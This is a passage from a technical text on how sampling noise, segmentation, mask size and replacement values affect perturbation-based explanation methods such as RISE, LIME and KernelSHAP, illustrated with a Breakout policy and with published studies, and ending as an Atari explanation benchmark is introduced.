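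With 20 masks, the standard error is 0.049, about as large as the gap. The normal approximation gives a 15% chance that the paddle ranks above the ball. Counting every possible sample gives a 13% chance of a reversed order and a 5% chance of an exact tie. It takes 76 masks to make the gap two standard errors wide, which lowers the chance of a reversal to about 2%.

The ball's and paddle's scores are each much noisier than the difference between them. With 80 masks, intervals of two standard errors run from 0.35 to 0.65 for the ball and from 0.30 to 0.60 for the paddle. These intervals mostly overlap, yet the difference is more than two standard errors from zero. This is because both scores depend on the same masks, so a sample with many high-scoring masks raises them together. To tell whether one region outranks another, it is therefore better to calculate an interval for the difference.

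### What a high state-value does to RISE

Adding 10 to every output, as a high state-value would do to a Q-value, changes neither the policy's preferences nor the true gap. But a mask that shows only the ball now adds 20.4 to the difference, and one that shows only the paddle subtracts 20.2. The standard deviation per mask rises from 0.218 to about 14.4, and the number of masks needed for the gap to reach two standard errors rises from 76 to about 330,000. With 8,000 masks, the number Petsiuk and colleagues used for RISE on ResNet50, the order would still be wrong about 38% of the time. They were explaining class probabilities, which never exceed 1, so an offset this large could not occur in their experiments.

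The noise comes from uneven coverage. RISE divides each region's total by pN, the number of masks expected to show it, but the actual number varies by chance. If the expected number is 10 out of 20 masks, the ball might appear in 11 and the paddle in 9. Adding 10 to every output would then raise the ball's score by 11 and the paddle's by 9. This difference depends only on the masks and would be the same on any image.

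LIME and KernelSHAP don't have this problem in their usual forms. As with the smaller offset in the previous section, LIME's intercept absorbs the constant, and KernelSHAP subtracts it as part of φ₀ before the fit. Both remove it exactly, for every sample of masks. LIME needs its intercept for this. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, write the surrogate without one, and in that form the region weights would have to absorb the constant.

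RISE can borrow the same idea by subtracting a baseline from every output, but the choice of baseline matters:

| Outputs given to RISE | Standard deviation of the gap, per mask | Masks needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.218 | 76 |
| Original plus 10 | 14.4 | about 330,000 |
| Plus 10, minus the output for the fully masked image | 0.218 | 76 |
| Plus 10, minus the average output over all masks | 0.184 | 54 |
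| Plus 10, minus the output for the full image | 0.921 | about 1,360 |
| Plus 10, each total divided by the number of masks that actually showed the region | 0.464 | 344 |

The average over the masks is a sensible default because it is close to the outputs used in the calculation and requires no extra runs of the network. Dividing by the actual count removes any constant, however large, but adds some noise. None of these corrections helps with the part of the state-value that changes from mask to mask, such as the drop when a mask hides the upper bricks. Removing that part requires explaining the advantage instead of the Q-value.

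### LIME's narrow kernel

LIME weights each mask by its closeness to the original image, so a narrow kernel can leave almost all masks with negligible influence. Tan and colleagues calculate this effect for image LIME with its default width σ = 0.25 and a distance that counts hidden superpixels. A mask that hides k superpixels then has a weight of e^(−16k), which is about 10⁻⁷ when one superpixel is hidden and about 10⁻⁷⁰ when half of 20 are hidden.

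In the version they analyse, a coin toss decides whether each superpixel stays visible. Most masks therefore hide about half of the image, and only about 2 in 100,000 hide no more than one of the 20 superpixels. A run with 1,000 masks will probably contain none of these. Each extra hidden superpixel divides a mask's weight in the regression by about 9 million, so the few masks that hide the fewest superpixels outweigh all the others combined. The regression therefore estimates 20 coefficients from what are in effect a few images, and those images change from run to run.

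The software also uses a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the quantity being minimised, with λ = 1 by default. Because the squared errors are multiplied by 10⁻⁷ or less, the penalty almost entirely determines the fit and pulls the coefficients towards zero. The ranking then depends on tiny differences between them. Choosing the number of visible superpixels at random first, as Ribeiro and colleagues describe, would make nearly complete images much more common, but each would still have a sample weight of only 10⁻⁷ against a penalty strength of 1.

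To test this, Tan and colleagues picked one image from each of 100 ImageNet classes and ran LIME on each image with ten random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a random generator, so each seed produces its own set of masks. They compared the 20 top-ranked superpixels from each pair of runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists. With the default width, the index was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 masks, so two runs agreed on about 11 of their 20 superpixels. That is close to chance for some images, because two random lists of 20 from an image with 40 superpixels would share about ten.

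LIME became more stable when Tan and colleagues widened the kernel or dropped the distance weights. Removing only the ridge penalty helped less, because too few masks still had enough weight to affect the regression much. Their method, GLIME-Binomial, draws masks in proportion to their weights, so every mask counts equally in the regression. They prove that it converges to the same explanation as LIME as the number of samples grows, and report stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples.

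The GLIME paper also claims that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster than LIME, based on two theorems about how many masks are enough. LIME's bound grows with 2^(8d) · e^(8/σ²), where d is the number of superpixels, while GLIME-Binomial's grows with e^(4/σ²) and a power of d. The theorems don't show that LIME needs as many masks as its bound, because they only prove that this number is sufficient. At σ = 0.25 even the smaller bound contains a factor of e⁶⁴, about 6 × 10²⁷, so it can't explain why 400 samples were enough. The tiny weights are better evidence for the diagnosis than the difference between the bounds.

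In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) ran LIME with many kernel widths on a small one-dimensional dataset. As the kernel widened, the weights became more stable, but R², the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, fell. OptiLIME therefore lets the user set a value of R², such as 0.9, and searches for the widest kernel that reaches it. Visani and colleagues also used it to explain a mortality model's predictions for two people from a health survey. The search selected a narrower kernel for one of them, and that person's explanation was less stable. Each search took about two minutes on a laptop, which would be slow for a policy that makes 900 decisions a minute.

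This seems to contradict *GLIME*, where narrow kernels gave an R² close to zero, but the ridge penalty explains at least part of the difference. Visani, Bagli and Chesani argue that LIME doesn't need a penalty, because the network's outputs contain no measurement noise, and show that with a narrow kernel a penalty of 1 flattens a line that would otherwise fit well. Widening the kernel also changes the quantity being estimated, as the ball's weight showed. If a user widens it until the maps agree, the maps partly describe how the network responds to mostly hidden frames instead of to this frame.

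### How feature selection turns small errors into different lists

When LIME reports only the K most important regions, a tiny change in two weights can replace one region with another. Suppose we use 20 equally weighted coin-toss masks on the Breakout example and ask for a single region. The lasso first picks the region whose visibility correlates most strongly with the score. We calculate, again with a normal approximation, that it picks the paddle instead of the ball in about 11% of runs. In those runs the explanation leaves out the ball completely, even though the weights may have changed very little.

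Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) showed this effect in *S-LIME* on a model that classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements. They ran LIME 100 times on one case, using 1,000 samples and asking for five features each time. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order varied.

In a second experiment, they explained a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 points in time, or 600 inputs. The following Jaccard indices average all pairs of 20 runs, for lists of one to five features:

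| Features in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour model, LIME | 0.61 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Tumour model, S-LIME | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis model, first patient, LIME | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Sepsis model, first patient, S-LIME | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 1.0 |

In the first row, the same two features always rank highest, but their order varies between runs. The sepsis results are more relevant to a policy that sees several frames. A 7 × 7 grid applied separately to four frames has 196 regions, many of which show nearly the same thing at slightly different times, so near-ties in the ranking are likely.

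S-LIME tests each of these contests before it accepts the winner. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be the estimated correlations (with what the surrogate hasn't yet explained) of the two leading candidates, and let s² be the variance per sample of the difference between them. S-LIME accepts the leader if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z_α · √(2s²/n)

Here n is the number of samples and Z_α is the cut-off from the normal distribution, 1.64 for a 5% risk. The factor of 2 accounts for the sampling error of a second run, because the test checks whether that run would produce the same winner. If the test fails, S-LIME draws more samples and starts again. It estimates how many it needs as n · (Z_α/Z_p)², where Z_p is the cut-off that the current samples would just pass. For example, a comparison that passes only at the 20% level with 1,000 samples needs about 3,800 to pass at the 5% level.

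The better results in the table therefore require more sampling. Zhou and colleagues allowed S-LIME up to 10,000 samples for the tumour model and 100,000 for the sepsis model, while LIME had 1,000. They needed the upper limit because S-LIME would otherwise keep sampling indefinitely to rank two equally important features. In that case, it makes more sense to report both features.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two measures that users can apply to their own repeated runs. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) is how often the 95% confidence intervals for a feature's weight overlap between pairs of runs. Both range from 0 to 100. The team tested the indices on a credit model with 20 inputs, running LIME ten times for one applicant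 and keeping seven features. One choice of kernel width and ridge penalty gave high values on both indices, while a poor choice gave explanations that changed with every call.

Both indices are easy to misread. Two random lists of seven features out of 20 share 35% of their features on average, so a VSI of 35 for such lists means no agreement beyond chance. If the intervals behind the CSI are correct, two of them overlap about 99% of the time, even when each run uses few masks, because fewer masks produce wider intervals. A high CSI therefore suggests that the stated uncertainty is about right, but not that it is small.

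### KernelSHAP and its newer estimators

KernelSHAP has no distance kernel to tune, but it also uses a sample of the masks. In the Breakout example, it needs six masks besides the full and the empty image. If a sample contains five of them once each and misses the one that hides only the ball, the fit gives 0.325 for the ball, 0.4125 for the paddle and 0.0625 for the scoreboard, instead of the Shapley values of 0.45, 0.35 and 0. The contributions still add up to exactly 0.8 because the fit is constrained to that total, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual values are accurate.

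In 2020, Covert and Lee studied this error by repeating the explanation of a single prediction 250 times, using a model on census income data. They split the error into bias, the distance between the average over many runs and the true value, and variance, the scatter around that average. They could not prove that KernelSHAP is unbiased, so they derived a version that is. In the experiment, almost all of the error in both versions was variance, and the original had much less of it, so they recommend the original.

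The difference probably comes partly from their formulas. The original subtracts the output for the empty image from every sampled output before averaging. The unbiased version instead makes one fixed correction based on how often each region is expected to be visible, so a large constant in the outputs leaves noise in the result, as it does in RISE.

Covert and Lee also suggested pairing each mask with its complement, which shows exactly the regions that the mask hides. In the Breakout example, the ball's Shapley value was the midpoint between the two values that one such pair gives. Pairing ensures that a sample contains both masks equally often, which random sampling alone does not. For the unbiased version, Covert and Lee prove that pairing reduces the variance under a condition on the outputs, even though each pair requires two runs of the network. In their experiments, they found a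 similar reduction for the original version.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that the error of the original KernelSHAP shrinks as 1/√n, which Covert and Lee had only conjectured, and give a formula for its size. In a test with four features and 1,000 repetitions, the formula already matched the observed scatter at 256 samples. They also prove that paired sampling gives the exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two features. The ball and the paddle interact only with each other, so any two different pairs of masks are enough to give exactly 0.45, 0.35 and 0.

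Pairing removes the error from two-way interactions, but it can leave an error when three regions interact, as they may in a policy. In the second version of the example, the score is 1 only if all three regions are visible, so the correct value is 1/3 for each. Two pairs of masks, one for the ball and one for the paddle, instead give these two regions 0.5 each and the scoreboard 0. Mayer and Wüthrich lean towards an alternative, PermutationSHAP, which reveals the features one at a time in a random order and then in the reverse order. With two-way interactions, one order and its reverse are enough, because each region in an interacting pair then comes first once and second once.

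Changing which masks are drawn can also reduce the error. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) uses leverage scores, which measure how much a single data point can influence a regression. The score of a mask that shows s out of M regions is proportional to 1/C(M, s), so masks can be drawn by choosing s uniformly from 1 to M − 1 and then choosing s regions at random to show. On a 7 × 7 grid, about 4% of these masks show or hide exactly one region, compared with 23% in standard KernelSHAP, so more of the masks are of medium size.

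The resulting method, Leverage SHAP, needs a number of network runs that grows only slightly faster than the number of regions. It guarantees that its estimates fit the masked outputs nearly as well as the true Shapley values do. This is weaker than guaranteeing that each region's value is accurate, but in experiments its values were also more accurate than KernelSHAP's. The advantage was largest when there were many features relative to the number of samples, as is usual with images.

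Explaining a policy requires a new explanation for every state, and the work starts again whenever training changes the policy. For this reason, Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, reject sampling for each state. Their method, FastSVERL, trains a second network to predict the Shapley values for any state. This network trains on states that the policy visits, each with randomly hidden features, using the same weighted regression that KernelSHAP solves. If its predictions for a state don't add up to the required total, FastSVERL spreads the difference equally over the features. The trained network always gives the same answer for the same state, but its training is still random, so another run with different draws would produce a somewhat different explainer.

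### Fixed seeds, paired masks and more samples

Fixing the seed is the easiest way to get repeatable maps. Every run then uses the same masks and returns the same result, but that result is no closer to the true value. In the Breakout example with 20 masks, the paddle ranks above the ball for about 13% of seeds. Anyone who fixes one of these seeds will see that wrong order on every run and have no reason to doubt it.

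A fixed seed is useful for checking code and for comparing two networks on the same masks, but it also produces the same coverage pattern on every frame. When the state-value is high, a region that the masks happened to leave visible too often will stay bright throughout a video of RISE maps, as if the policy constantly relied on it. Repeating the analysis with a second seed reveals this artifact because the bright region moves.

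Pairing also works for RISE when p = 0.5. In the Breakout example, each pair of complementary masks adds either 0.1 or nothing to the ball's lead over the paddle, so the paddle can't rank above the ball. A constant offset has no effect, because every region is visible in exactly half of the masks. With other values of p, the complement shows a different share of the image, so this simple form of pairing no longer fits the method.

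More masks always help, but a number large enough for one frame may be too small for the next, where two regions may be closer in importance or the outputs may vary more. It is therefore better to set the precision than the number of masks, by drawing masks until the interval for the difference of interest is narrow enough and reporting that interval with the map. Covert and Lee developed such a stopping rule for KernelSHAP, and S-LIME's test does the same for lists of features. Saini and Prasad (2021), in *Select Wisely and Explain*, choose each new sample where their surrogate is most uncertain, while keeping it close to the original input. This can save runs of the network, but the samples are no longer independent, so the simple formula for the standard error doesn't apply.

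### Repeatable and still wrong

These intervals measure how far an estimate may be from the value the method would reach with unlimited masks, not whether the user interprets that value correctly. RISE gives the irrelevant scoreboard a score of 0.275 even with every mask included, so more sampling only brings the estimate closer to 0.275.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, observed something similar in trained models. They generated data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide it into six groups. Only three features determined the label within each group. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each group, asking for three features each time. For several groups, LIME mostly selected the features the tree had used to form the groups and missed those that determined the label within them. When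 they drew the samples for one of these points from a range ten times narrower, LIME selected the right features. The failure came from the size of the neighbourhood, so more samples from the wider range would have confirmed the wrong features. The test is imperfect because the known answer describes the process that generated the data, and the forest may have learned something slightly different.

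Part of the evidence for GLIME is open to a similar doubt. With σ = 0.25, the published formula for GLIME-Binomial keeps each superpixel visible with a probability of about 0.9999999. By our arithmetic, 400 masks of an image with 50 superpixels would then hide an average of 0.002 superpixels in total. If the experiment followed the formula at that setting, almost every run consisted of 400 copies of the unmasked image. Such runs would agree perfectly but contain no information about any region. The concern doesn't apply to wider kernels, where GLIME-Binomial hides superpixels and still needed fewer samples than LIME. It also doesn't apply to the variant that adds noise to the image instead of masking it.

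Visani and colleagues likewise say that a LIME explanation that scores as stable on their indices may still represent the model poorly.

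## Controlled tests of regions, mask size and replacement values

With more masks, repeated runs of LIME give more similar maps, but maps made with different settings still differ because the settings determine the values that the estimates approach. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) derived these values for image LIME in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*. If all masks count equally, each region's weight approaches the mean output with the region visible minus the mean output with it hidden. This difference depends on how the image is divided into regions and on the replacement value, because both determine which masked images the network receives.

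This difference should also roughly hold for LIME with distance weights, if the software measures distance as Garreau and Mardaoui describe. Tan and colleagues got near-zero weights because they measured distance by counting hidden superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui say the default is cosine distance, which depends on the share of superpixels hidden. With that measure, we calculate that a mask hiding half the superpixels has a weight of about 0.50. Near-zero weights are therefore a problem with counting hidden superpixels, so users need to know which measure their version of LIME uses.

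### Cutting the image into regions

To see how superpixel boundaries affect LIME's weights, Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1. If it spans p superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(p−1), even when only a small part of the shape crosses a border. These values matched the results of running LIME on a handwritten digit five times per case, with 1,000 masks per run.

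Suppose a Breakout policy's score rises by 1 when the whole ball is visible and by 0.3 when the paddle is visible. While the ball is inside one grid cell, LIME gives that cell 1 and the paddle's cell 0.3. When the ball reaches a corner where four cells meet, LIME gives each of the four 0.125, so the paddle's cell now ranks first although the policy hasn't changed. KernelSHAP gives the four cells 0.25 each, which still adds up to 1, but the paddle's cell again ranks first. RISE is less affected because its grid shifts from mask to mask. The effect would also be smaller for a network that recognises half a ball.

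In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of dividing scanned pages into regions for LIME. They trained a ResNet-50 classifier on RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, and ran LIME on its outputs for invoices, budgets and forms. They varied the regions but kept the same classifier and black replacement value. The regions included superpixels from Quickshift (LIME's default) and SLIC, and text boxes from text-recognition software. Agreement is the average rank correlation between repeated runs.

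| Regions | Agreement | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes, background as one region | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, background in a 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes, background in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

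Agreement falls as the background grid gets finer because more weights must be estimated from the same number of masks, so this part of the difference is sampling error.

Using only text boxes as regions gave the best scores on both faithfulness tests, but adding the background as a single region cut the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179. Hiding that region turns most of a white page black, which may change the classifier's output more than hiding any of the text does. The tests may also contribute to the gap because they hide and restore the regions in the segmentation. With only text boxes, the white background may stay in place throughout.

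The choice of regions can also hide a shortcut. Earlier studies found that classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP often recognise a document by an identification code printed on it, and that their accuracy drops when the codes are obscured. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages. LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them when the regions were text boxes. When the regions were SLIC superpixels, the code reached the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. They attribute the lower ranks to superpixels that merge the small code with the surrounding paper, though sampling noise may explain some of them. The study doesn't report erasing the code on these 15 pages to confirm that the classifier used it there.

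The settings of a superpixel algorithm can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), Schallner, Rabold and colleagues explained a malaria classifier's output for 85 infected blood cells and compared LIME's top region with an area that people had marked. The overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.52 with default Quickshift, 0.89 with tuned Quickshift, 0.96 with SLIC and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed. They tuned these settings to maximise the overlap, so the figures measure plausibility, or how well a region can fit the marked area, and not whether the classifier relied on that area.

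In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) made a much larger comparison of faithfulness scores on photographs. They split masking methods into their parts, recombined the parts into more than 300 pipelines, and tested these on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers. The score was the insertion area minus the deletion area, in percent. Replacing a 7 × 7 grid with about 49 SLIC superpixels raised the average score by 2.2 to 2.9 points, depending on whether the pipeline used the LIME, SHAP or RISE formula. On the same regions, the scores of the three formulas differed by at most 1.2 points. Blending scores smoothly across region borders, as RISE does, added about 2 points on the grid and 0.8 with SLIC.

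The SHAP results need some caution because Pihlgren and Främling multiply both the outputs and the mask entries by the kernel weight before an ordinary least-squares fit. This squares the weights in the minimised quantity, so their formula is not the KernelSHAP regression described earlier. The advantage of SLIC may also not carry over to other images. On the scanned documents, the 4 × 4 grid did better than SLIC on insertion but worse on deletion.

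### Mask size and the share of the image hidden

Smaller regions locate an effect more precisely, but each one has less effect. If the network recognises an object only when all k of its regions are visible, and each region is visible with probability q, then showing one of those regions instead of hiding it raises the average output by q^(k−1). Halving the width and height of the regions makes k about four times as large. If either of two regions is enough by itself, showing one instead of hiding it raises the average output by 1 − q.

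| What the output requires | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| All of 4 regions | 0.125 | 0.729 |
| All of 16 smaller regions | 0.00003 | 0.206 |
| Either of 2 regions | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Masks that hide little are better at finding an object that must be visible as a whole, while masks that hide a lot are better at finding two cues that can replace each other, because each cue matters only when the other is hidden. Hiding one region at a time would give both cues a score of zero. No single q works well for everything a policy might depend on, so a region with a low score at one q is worth checking at another.

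Pihlgren and Främling also varied the share of regions hidden. In one scheme, a coin toss decided whether to hide each region. Another started with masks that hide or show as few regions as possible, as standard KernelSHAP software does. With 49 regions, even a set of 8,000 such masks includes only masks that hide at most three regions or show at most three. With 4,000 or 8,000 masks and the LIME, SHAP and RISE formulas, the coin-toss masks scored 24.0 to 25.8 and the others 17.8 to 18.8. The test may favour the coin-toss masks because it covers the image in steps from 0% to 100%, and so scores the maps largely on half-hidden images.

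The choice of formula mattered much more with few masks. With 50 coin-toss masks, RISE scored 16.0 and LIME scored 6.8. At that number, the LIME fit estimates 49 weights and a constant from 50 outputs, so it can reproduce the outputs almost exactly without averaging out chance effects. The finding that the formula hardly matters therefore holds only when there are many more masks than regions.

### Regions that look like their replacement

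If a region already looks the same as its replacement, hiding it changes nothing. LIME and KernelSHAP then give it a score of zero, whatever the network does with that part of the image. Garreau and Mardaoui derive the exact weight for a network that simply adds up pixel values xᵤ, each multiplied by a coefficient λᵤ:

βⱼ = Σ λᵤ · (xᵤ − rᵤ), summed over the pixels u in region j

A pixel's importance is its coefficient times the distance between its value and the replacement value r. A test on a handwritten digit used black as the replacement. One superpixel lay where the coefficients were large but contained only black pixels, and its weight was zero, as predicted.

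LIME's default superpixel algorithm groups pixels of similar colour, and its default replacement is each superpixel's mean colour, so the more similar the pixels in a superpixel are, the less masking changes them. In a photograph, masking still removes texture and fine detail. In an Atari game, however, many objects have one flat colour. If a superpixel fitted the paddle exactly, masking it would leave the frame unchanged, and LIME would report that the paddle has no influence. This problem follows from the definitions, and a user can check for it by looking at a few masked frames before running the network.

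### Masked images outside the training data

Training makes a network's outputs accurate on images like its training images, but does little to control its outputs on other images. This is why Atrey and colleagues object that a network may react to the strangeness of a masked frame as well as to the missing object.

Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested whether LIME's masked images differ from training images. For each of 188 ImageNet photographs, they compared masked versions with randomly chosen images from the class the network had predicted. A statistical test detected a difference in all 188 cases, with as few as 50 masked images, and the network's outputs also differed. But the masked images in each comparison all came from one photograph, while the other images showed many different scenes, so the test would probably have detected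 a difference even if the masks had been harmless. The difference in outputs is also ambiguous, because hiding the object would cause it too.

Retraining a network on masked images gives a better idea of how much information the masks remove. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact images classified 76.68% of intact images correctly, but only 0.5% of the modified ones. Networks trained from scratch on modified images reached 63.53%. The modified images therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it. These masks scattered single pixels across the image, so the figures may overstate how badly a network handles larger and smoother masks such as those of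 RISE.

*DECAF* (You, 2026), published in August, tries to separate the two effects without retraining. It takes two images that differ in one factor, such as the background, reveals both step by step from the same uninformative starting image, and records the difference between the network's two outputs at each step. The final difference, with both images fully visible, is the reference. Earlier differences in the same direction count as evidence, and those in the opposite direction count as contradiction. If the final difference is below a chosen threshold, all earlier differences count as fragility, because the network reacted to the factor only while the images were incomplete.

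In Breakout, the pair might be two frames with different numbers on the scoreboard. If the advantage of "left" is the same in both complete frames but differs by 0.3 when they are half hidden, that 0.3 is fragility. A map built from half-hidden frames could wrongly show it as reliance on the scoreboard.

In a test with 72 image classifiers, changing only the way the images were revealed raised the total response by nearly 80%. Evidence barely changed, while fragility grew more than fourfold. The same classifiers would therefore have appeared far more sensitive to the background on the same image pairs. Fragility doesn't identify the cause, though, because a network that is close to switching between two answers may also react to incomplete images. The method also needs a trustworthy final pair of images. If the second image is made by painting over a region, the reference depends on the replacement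 value.

### Blur, mean images, generated filling and retraining

Researchers have proposed several ways to make masked images less strange, and each relies on an assumption about the network. Blur avoids hard edges and keeps a region's general colour, but it effectively removes the region only if the network can't use what remains. If a Breakout policy needs only the ball's rough position, which blur leaves visible, the map will understate the ball's importance.

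Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement value carries no information only if the network has learned this in training. A mean colour or mean image does not necessarily meet this condition. For example, the average Breakout frame has a faint smear in place of the ball, which never occurs in the game.

A generative model can instead fill the gap with something realistic. *GANMEX* (2020) uses a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images, to create replacement images for comparing one class with another. In a retraining test, its maps did better than those with an all-zero replacement, and hiding patches with the generated images gave the best result overall. This approach assumes that whatever the generator puts in the gap is the right comparison. If it draws the ball back in because the paddle's position makes a ball likely, hiding the ball will seem to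 have no effect. The map shows what happens without a ball only if the generator leaves it out, and the image can look realistic in either case.

Training a network on masked images makes the masks familiar to it. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a version named Eval-X, which trains a substitute network while hiding each pixel with a probability of 50%. This assumes that the substitute relies on the same things as the original. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) argues that the training procedures differ so much that findings about one network may not hold for the other. If a policy learns by playing, training with masked frames also changes the agent's actions, so it visits different states and may learn an entirely different strategy.

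### Faithfulness tests depend on the replacement value too

Deletion and insertion tests also mask the image, so a map made with black masks may have an advantage if the test uses black too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) examined how much such scores depend on the details of the test. It used one classifier, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), four saliency methods and an edge detector. The test replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image, one at a time, and averaged the drop in the network's output. The gradient multiplied by the input ranked first when the replacement was the mean colour, but DeepSHAP, a SHAP variant for neural networks, ranked first when the replacements were random colours.

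Reversing the order of deletion changed the ranking even more. Tomsett and colleagues removed the least important pixels first, so a good map should have kept the output high for longer. The edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition now came out best, although the edge detector doesn't use the network. Both give low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting them with the mean colour removes little that matters for classification. Painting the mean colour along an edge changes the contrast but doesn't remove the edge.

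The ranking of methods also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. Without the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently, the highest value was 0.37. The method with the best average score may therefore be a poor choice for the frame a user wants to explain. Tomsett and colleagues stress that results for one classifier show only that these tests can be unreliable, not that they always are.

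Hooker and colleagues proposed fixing the deletion test by retraining. Their procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), removes the pixels a saliency method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains new networks on the modified data, and measures how far accuracy falls. They checked it on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 carried information about the label. When they ranked the 12 useless features first, accuracy still fell quickly in the ordinary deletion test, which therefore gave a good score to a completely wrong ranking. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

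On three sets of photographs, several widely used gradient methods did no better under ROAR than a random ranking. Hooker and colleagues didn't test LIME, KernelSHAP or RISE. ROAR also scores a method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the map of one decision is right. And if two features carry the same information, the retrained network's accuracy may not drop until both are removed, even if the original network used only one.

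A retrained network can also learn the class from the shape of the mask. If a method marks the outline of a bird and the test paints that area grey, the network can learn to recognise the bird-shaped hole. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that the accuracy a retrained network can reach depends on how much information about the class remains in the modified image. The shape of the hole is part of that image, so a map that finds the object precisely could get a worse score than one that marks a shapeless area of the same size.

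### Atari frames, frame stacks and camera images

In a game with a black background, covering the ball with a black patch produces a normal-looking picture without the ball. But a black patch can't measure the importance of empty space, because it leaves the picture unchanged. The tunnel in the Breakout wall, which Greydanus and colleagues found to matter to their agent, is a black gap between bricks. With black masks, LIME and KernelSHAP would give exactly zero to a region entirely inside the gap, however much the policy depended on it. A grey or brick-coloured patch would close the gap and could reveal its effect. The choice between black and grey has reversed a published result on Atari agents, as the next section describes.

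Black rarely represents empty space in a robot's camera image. A black rectangle on a wooden table looks more like an object or a hole, and a policy trained to avoid obstacles may steer around it. The map would then mark that part of the table as important because the policy reacted to the patch. Comparing maps made with several replacement values is one way to detect this. A later section covers measurements of how well such maps agree in robot tasks.

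Masking only some of the stacked frames can create false motion. If a mask blacks out some bricks in the latest frame but not in the three earlier ones, the bricks seem to have just disappeared, which in Breakout means that the ball has just hit them. If the mask covers the bricks in all four frames, the stack shows an old hole instead. The policy may respond differently to these two cases, and only the second comes close to testing whether it relies on the bricks. A moving ball is harder to hide because a fixed patch may cover it in only some frames, so that it seems to appear from nowhere or vanish in flight. The mask has to follow the ball through the stack to hide it consistently.

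Superpixels make it hard to compare maps over time. *LIMEcraft* (2021), a tool that lets users draw their own regions, warns that image noise can greatly change the superpixels and thus which areas LIME marks as relevant. If the software segments each frame separately, superpixel 12 may be the ball in one frame and part of the wall in the next. The ball may also have its own superpixel in one frame and share one with the background in the next, which changes its score, as it did for the identification codes. A fixed grid keeps the regions the same, but the ball's score then changes whenever the ball crosses a cell border. In a game, one can avoid both problems by reading the objects' positions from the console's memory and using the objects as regions. A robot's camera doesn't provide these positions, so another model first has to find and track the objects, and its errors become part of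 the explanation.

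## Benchmarks that score one decision at a time

A benchmark runs several explanation methods on the same policy and frames, then scores all the resulting maps the same way. In 2021 Huber and colleagues posted what they believed was the first such test of faithfulness for reinforcement learning agents, and the journal version appeared in 2022. They compared LIME, RISE and three other masking methods on agents that play Atari games.

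The benchmark uses one DQN trained for each of four games. DQNs play Breakout and Space Invaders very well and Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly, so the benchmark covers both strong and weak agents. Three of the methods hide one spot at a time. Occlusion Sensitivity slides a square patch over the frame and records how far the Q-value of the chosen action drops. Noise Sensitivity is the local blur of Greydanus and colleagues. SARFA converts the Q-values to probabilities and measures the effect on the chosen action separately from the effect on the others. The benchmark also tests three versions of LIME, with superpixels from SLIC, Quickshift or Felzenszwalb (another standard segmentation algorithm).

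### Adapting the insertion test to Q-values

Huber and colleagues scored the maps of 1,000 states per game with the insertion test, restoring 84 pixels (about 1.2% of the frame) at each step. They ran four variants, one for each combination of starting frame and tracked output. The starting frame was either black, which matches the background of most Atari games, or random noise. The output was either the Q-value of the chosen action or its advantage.

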